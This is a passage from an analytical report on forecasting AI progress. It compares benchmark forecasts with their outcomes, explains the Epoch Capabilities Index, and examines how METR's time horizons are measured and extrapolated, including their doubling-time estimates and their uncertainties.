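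Near the ceiling, each additional solved challenge also affects the fit more. Going from 20 solved challenges to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, or about two and a half weeks of progress at the 2025 pace, while going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72, or about four months. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the fit can't include it. By February 2026, ten months before the date of the 97% forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic runs.

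Scores near zero cause a similar problem. Pimpale and colleagues had 13 models with both an Elo rating and a Cybench score from their own scaffold, and none solved more than 20% of the tasks. Their forecast therefore depended on the steep middle of the curve, though they had data only from the bottom. Ho and colleagues point out that future performance is especially hard to predict at that stage.

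### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. It drew 421 respondents. According to Epoch AI's analysis, most had some experience in AI, but no more than five years. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Benchmark | Best score the survey gave | Pimpale and colleagues, low elicitation | Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Survey median | Outcome |
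|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |

The low-elicitation forecasts are for a plain scaffold, while the outcomes are the best published results, so those forecasts should come out low. The high-elicitation forecasts and the survey medians are fairer to compare with the outcomes. Both were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Metaculus, a forecasting website, posted the same questions. Its Cybench forecast of 70.3% was better and its SWE-bench Verified forecast of 89.3% was slightly worse, but only 8 people answered the first question and 12 the second.

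The survey's errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were about equal when measured in time, although the Cybench error was almost three times as large in percentage points (20 versus 7). At the pace each benchmark's log-odds actually rose in 2025, the survey median was about six months behind on Cybench and five months ahead on SWE-bench Verified. The two measures differ because a gap of a few points near the top of an S-curve can represent as much progress as a large gap in the middle.

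The RE-Bench score that nearly matched the forecast comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. If the model had scored 0.5 on the other two, its average would have been 0.95. But Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The starting score is not a clean comparison either. Binksmith and colleagues explain that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.61 by taking the best of 128 half-hour attempts on each problem.

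Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach particular scores. They estimated a range of dates by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing their data points at random 10,000 times and refitting the curves each time. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the level of a human expert, their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The five-problem result passed that level about a year before the best guess. That is within the interval, but this is a weak test of the forecast because the interval spans almost eight years.

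For 90% on Cybench with high elicitation, the best guess was again December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Opus 4.6 solved 35 challenges in February 2026, and would need to solve one of the five that Anthropic leaves out to reach 90% of the full set. So a model very probably reached 90% before the interval began. Bootstrapping shows how much a forecast depends on which models are in the data, but doesn't account for later models improving faster than all of them.

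### Why the forecasts missed

Pimpale and colleagues had identified the most likely cause in advance. Nearly all the models they studied had improved through larger and better pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too low, including the high-elicitation ones.

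Later data partly support that explanation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That speedup began five months before the first reasoning models, so something else, or noise in the data, must account for part of it. Reasoning models also don't explain why the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

Elicitation probably mattered too. The low- and high-elicitation forecasts were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, where engineers had already put a lot of work into scaffolds, but only 11 points apart on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to how little work had gone into elicitation on Cybench. A forecast based on the best scaffolds of 2024 could not include improvements that nobody had yet tried to make.

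The survey respondents went wrong on Cybench for other reasons. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left and found two common reasons. Some people thought the challenges were hard and did not extrapolate from past scores. Others expected AI companies to keep high scores quiet, because a strong result on a hacking benchmark would invite scrutiny. The best published score does depend partly on what companies choose to publish, and the concern had some basis. o3 still had no public Cybench score in May 2025, although OpenAI had reported its results on the company's own hacking challenges. But the other results that were published were high.

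The outdated baseline may explain about half of the miss. The median respondent predicted a rise from 35% to 62%, or 1.11 in log-odds. The same log-odds rise from o1's 45% would give 71%. This assumes that o1's score is comparable with the final one, which is doubtful because Wei and colleagues list the government test of o1 as allowing ten attempts per challenge.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks all of this was right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores ended up near 81%. Flawed problems, which probably make up 5% to 10% of the benchmark, don't fully explain it. Part of the explanation may be that some respondents started from o3's early score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept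 that score, because o3 had five tries at each problem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar mistake in AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, the score reaches 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

A single impressive result can shift forecasts too far. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous record was 2%. The survey's overall median forecast was 40%, very close to the final score of 40.7%. But respondents who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the accuracy of the combined median was partly luck.

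### How sure the forecasters were

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain the result. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, and for Cybench, 70% did. The average across all five benchmarks in the survey was 81%.

That is a good result, but it rests on five outcomes. The hundreds of intervals are not independent tests, because one surprising score makes many respondents wrong at the same time. The respondents also did worse at forecasting AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their intervals included it.

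The accuracy of the survey's benchmark forecasts doesn't show whether autonomy will arrive early or late. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading would put the world on course for AI that matches humans at everything in 2030, the median respondent's date, but it also reports that people who expected it later forecast about as well as those who expected it sooner. By Epoch AI's count, the people with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are a poor guide to real work.

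### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a newer measure of general capability that avoids some of the problems of both Elo and PC-1. It uses benchmark results instead of votes on chat answers, and doesn't need every model to have taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues describe the model behind it:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If *α* is 3, a model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty would score σ(1.5), or 82%.

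A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but these links let the index keep rising as harder benchmarks replace saturated ones.

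Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the public index, which has no maximum.

Ho and colleagues did not include time in their statistical model, yet the capability of the best AI models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. They then tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as a hard case. The straight-line forecast was slightly too low for the following year, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. Epoch AI has since found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

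Forecasters would benefit from noticing such a break quickly. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and with realistic noise their method usually detected the change within two or three months. However, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, so a forecaster who sees the trend steepen should look for other evidence before adopting the steeper slope.

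A single number also hides differences between models. The ECI model predicts too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because Anthropic concentrates more on code. Elo has the same weakness, though the ECI does draw on coding tests. Epoch AI has built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On this scale, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Cybench was already saturated, so the evidence came mostly from newer, harder tests of whether models can write working attacks.

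### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, but they can't check its forecasts until the year ends. One question asks for the highest ECI score that Epoch AI will report by December 31. The prediction market Manifold has a similar question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In March 2026, its traders gave a 62% chance to a score of 170 or more, and they considered 170 to 175 the most likely range, at 29%.

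Epoch AI's table of scores allows a check partway through the year. Nine reasoning models set records between September 2024 and December 2025. A least-squares line through their scores rises by 13 points a year and reaches 160.7 on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, about seven weeks earlier than the line predicted. The test is slightly generous, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores whenever it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had 154.0 points in an earlier version of the table and 153.1 in a later one. Still, a straight line on this index did much better over six months than the S-curves for Cybench did over a year, perhaps because no new kind of model arrived in those six months.

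Extending the same line to the end of December gives 168, a little below the range that Manifold's traders favoured. An index value by itself doesn't show what work a model could do, so a forecaster has to translate it into something outside the scale, such as human working time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

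## Converting success rates into human working time

METR's time horizon measures an agent's ability in human working time. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To calculate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that describes how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

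### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with 170 tasks from three sets. Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revision of January 2026, has 228.

| Set | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
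| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with a scrambled word table |

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps, such as completing one word of code. Kwa and colleagues wrote SWAA to measure early models like GPT-3, which failed every task that takes a person more than a minute.

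A program scores every attempt. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance and counts each attempt as a success or a failure.

### Timing people

METR hires software, machine learning and security professionals with an average of about five years of experience. They work in the same environment as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The 2025 study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

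The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded at it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less and because it predicts agents' results better. RE-Bench problems instead all count as eight hours long, which was the human experts' time limit.

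Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, although only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that don't apply to a model. Some people lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early to move on to another task. But if only a few fast people finish a hard task, their times make it look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

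Kwa and colleagues also used their method for agents to calculate a time horizon for the professionals METR hired. It came to about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons that they ignore failed attempts. Taken at face value, it would mean that an agent needs a horizon of only 1.5 hours to match those professionals.

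### Fitting the curve

METR runs each agent about six times per task. It then fits a logistic curve like those for benchmark scores, except that this one falls as tasks get longer:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = a - b\log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The constant *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. METR fits *a* and *b* to the agent's successes and failures. It gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n* to keep large families from dominating the fit, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

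At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so *a* = *b* log₂ *t* and the horizon is

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$$

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Solving for *t* again gives

$$t_{80} = 2^{(a-1.386)/b}, \qquad \frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = 2^{1.386/b}$$

The ratio of the two horizons depends only on *b*, the steepness of the curve.

In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to the website Aigazine. The 80% horizon was about one hour. The ratio of the two horizons is therefore about 14.5, so *b* is 1.386 / log₂ 14.5, or 0.36. Since 14.5 hours is 870 minutes, *a* is 0.36 × log₂ 870, or 3.51. With *a* and *b*, we can predict the chance of success for any task length. For a four-hour task, the log-odds are 3.51 − 0.36 × log₂ 240 = 0.66, which is a 66% chance of success.

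A year earlier, the first version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio of about 4 means that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. For Opus 4.6, they fall by only about 30% per doubling. Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew almost 15-fold, but the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold. The task set changed between the two estimates, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the chosen success rate.

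*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, which is fairly close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far from the ratio for Opus 4.6.

The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. With these values, the predicted success rate on a four-hour task is still 66%. The correction mattered most at the edge of the data, where a strong model's 50% horizon lies.

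### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because many people or agents could split the work.

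An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so someone can't safely hand over jobs of that length. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the result soon becomes meaningless as the rate rises. For Opus 4.6, the original values of *a* and *b* give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. To measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

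A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can also succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

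Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the code well.

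Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Forecasters should therefore state which tasks a horizon comes from.

### Tasks that nobody timed

METR relies on expert judgement for tasks where it has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that these make up 29% of the 228 tasks, up from 12% in the original study. Expert estimates are especially common among the long tasks that matter most for current models. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

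The estimates are rough. METR compared them with human times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours or 32. Single human attempts are only slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task its author wrote, METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

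These errors probably make the 50% horizons of the strongest models too high. The tasks with the longest listed times will tend to be ones whose length someone overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for more human work than they require.

METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

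ErnestScribbler considered what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. It would barely affect how fast horizons grow, because it would shift the horizons of old and new models together.

### How much depends on the curve and the choice of tasks

METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on very easy tasks affect the estimate for very hard ones. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved.

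This happens because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them, fitting those failures requires a shallower curve, which stays above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures the curve becomes steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon. In METR's test the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The two horizons are therefore not independent measurements, and progress on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure.

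Gaps in the task set can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. The set had few tasks in either range, so a handful of results had a large effect on the fit.

METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and a factor of 2 at 80%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that METR's data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each model.

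The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that fall came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 repaired the scrambled language model on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded on half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. Opus 4.6 may simply be very good at optimisation problems like these.

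### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It holds fairly well overall, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

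A small improvement in an agent's success rate can greatly lengthen its 50% horizon. If an agent solves 50% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is two minutes. A new version that does five percentage points better on both has a horizon of 30 minutes, which is 15 times as long.

How people spend their time on short tasks may partly explain this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this time accounts for much of the difference in length between two tasks, length is a poor guide to which one is harder for an AI.

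Nguyen and Fithian compared two new statistical models with the version of METR's formula that uses one slope for every AI. Their Model 1 replaces log₂ *t* with a flexible function *f*(log₂ *t*), which can flatten or steepen but never fall. All AIs share the same function. Model 2 goes further and estimates a separate difficulty, *θ*, for each task:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = a - b\,\theta, \qquad \theta = f(\log_2 t) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

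The family effect accounts for groups of similar tasks that are all easier or harder than expected for their length, and the task effect does the same for single tasks. Model 2 also accounts for repeated attempts at a task tending to have the same result. In METR's data, an AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas the simpler formula predicts about 60%. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

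The models were tested with fivefold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. Each of the 79 task families was kept together, so a model could not score well just because the data used to fit it included a near-copy of the task. Both new models beat the simpler formula on all 12 scores, which combined four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. The improvement for any single AI was usually too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the combined results.

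The estimates changed most for six AIs, including GPT-4o, whose horizons METR had estimated at 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, all three fitted curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore affects the early part of METR's record, around the time of GPT-4, much more than the recent part.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled *a*, which measures each AI's general ability on these tasks, to fit METR's chart. The rescaled values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and better than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on its tasks well, even where the human times on its axis are misleading. A forecaster can trust the chart's ranking of models more than a claim that one model can do tasks ten times as long as another. However, Nguyen and Fithian assume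 that the tasks represent real work and that the human times have a consistent meaning.

The same problem could return with longer tasks. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length beyond that. If difficulty rises slowly between a week and a month of human work, a small improvement in ability could multiply the horizon several times. The horizon could also stall while ability keeps growing, if difficulty rises steeply over that range. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026, so the relationship between task length and difficulty needs to be checked again before results on those tasks are read as human weeks or months.

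## Extending the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend from a starting horizon and a doubling time, which is the number of months the best available horizon takes to double. Estimates of the doubling time range from about three to about seven months, depending on which models and tasks they cover. Even a one-year forecast depends heavily on which estimate the forecaster uses.

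### Fitting the line

Exponential growth looks like a straight line when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the horizon. METR takes the models that set a record, plots the logarithm of each one's 50% horizon against its release date, and fits a least-squares line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time *D* is one divided by the slope. The formula for extending the line is

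$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *t* is the number of months since then.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a time horizon of about five hours. If horizons double every seven months, the best horizon a year later should be 5 × 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours. If they double every four months, it should be 5 × 2³, or 40 hours. After two years the forecasts are 54 and 320 hours, so the ratio between them grows from 2.4 to 6.

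A trend line fitted to many models is more reliable than a comparison of two. In Time Horizon 1.1, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes 32 months later, which is 6.5 doublings, or one about every five months. METR's trend line through the record-setting models since 2023 gives a doubling every 4.3 months.

### Estimates of the doubling time

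METR calculated doubling times for several periods when it released Time Horizon 1.1. The last row of the table comes from the November 20, 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
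| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | With much longer tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The "seven months" figure comes from the top row, and "four months" comes from the 131-day estimate. Recent models have clearly improved faster than the long-run average. But the change from 165 days to 131 comes from the revised tasks, not from faster progress, because both figures cover the period since 2023. The revised tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

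The new estimate is within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. The interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 were already in the original set, the agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable than it would be if all the tasks were new.

The November figure implies faster growth than the 131-day estimate and slower growth than the 89-day one. It therefore shows that rapid growth continued through 2026, but it is no evidence that growth sped up further.

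These doubling times apply to software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other tasks, including science questions, self-driving and computer use. Together, the results suggested a similar trend, though METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy.

### How the older task set ran out

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's longest tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

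With so few failures on long tasks, the data hardly constrain where the fitted curve falls to 50%. METR's first confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was about 6 to 98 hours. After METR corrected its modelling mistake in March, the interval narrowed to 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is still more than 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings, which is over 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The measurement alone could not show whether Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the trend or slightly behind it.

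Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. The March correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to METR. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the four-month pace. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR published its notice about measurements above 16 hours in May.

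### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

A working week is about 40 hours, which matches what the four-month line from Opus 4.5 gives for November 2026. The seven-month line gives 16 hours. This is a success for the faster trend, but the comparison is rough because the five-hour figure for Opus 4.5 came from the older task set. The match also deserves limited weight because the four-month estimate was only one of several available a year earlier. A forecaster using the 89-day figure would have expected about 86 hours.

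Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, as Faisal notes, and METR's estimates for its older tasks were rough. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors in one direction do not. If the estimates for week-long tasks were all twice as long as they should be, and those for five-hour tasks were right, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40. The horizon would have doubled twice in the year since Opus 4.5 instead of three times, and the doubling time would be six months instead of four.

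The update also includes judgement tasks that no program can score, and models did much worse on them. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with checkable answers.

### What errors in the human times do to the trend

METR's analysis treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, published on November 29, 2026, included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and the trend. This made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

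An error that multiplies all time horizons by the same factor shifts forecast dates but does not change the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date on which horizons reach a given length by about four months if they double every 3.6 months, and by about eight months if they double every seven. Even a tenfold error, or 3.3 doublings, moves the date by only one year at the faster pace and by almost two at the slower one.

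An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them sooner than typical ones, and the public data can't rule this out. METR would then underestimate the length of hard tasks and the horizons of the newest models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect, and nobody yet knows which error is larger.

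### Exponential, faster or slower

As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR's formula for the horizon doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than from an assumption of the method. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

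METR also considered a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. It rejected the curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. Without such a sign, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off. That is a good reason not to forecast with a logistic curve, but it doesn't show that growth will never slow.

The comparison with a straight line and a hyperbola rules out only extreme alternatives. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* presents four reasonable curves fitted to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, which are similar over past results but give very different forecasts. Their scores for predicting held-out results differ by at most about six points, too little to choose between them.

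A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Take a 40-hour horizon as the starting point and consider three assumptions about the doublings that follow:

| Assumption | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows at once to a doubling every 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| Horizons keep doubling every 4 months | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| The first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before | 420 hours | 16,600 hours |

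At 2,000 working hours a year, the two-year forecasts range from about 11 weeks of human work to more than eight years. Under the third assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, which is the sum of the ever-shorter doubling times. After a year, however, the second and third forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.3. The interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, so with measurements that imprecise, it would take well over a year to distinguish the two curves.

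The fit can't show which of these curves is right, so an argument for any of them has to rest on reasons to expect the pace to change.

One reason to expect faster growth is that long projects can be divided. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, but a month of work usually has parts that different people can do. Cotra suggests that many projects of several months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others carrying it out. The horizon would then rise sharply with little further improvement in the models.

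Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work into pieces that can be done without that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would partly correct for work that is easy to divide.

A second reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On this basis, every member of the group now expects AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026) argues in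 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Doubling the historical pace would shorten the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, very close to the November figure. But horizons were already growing about that fast in 2024 and 2025, when AI contributed much less to research, so AI-driven research can't fully explain the steeper trend. A forecaster who starts from the 3.6-month trend and adds a further twofold speed-up may be counting part of the same acceleration twice.

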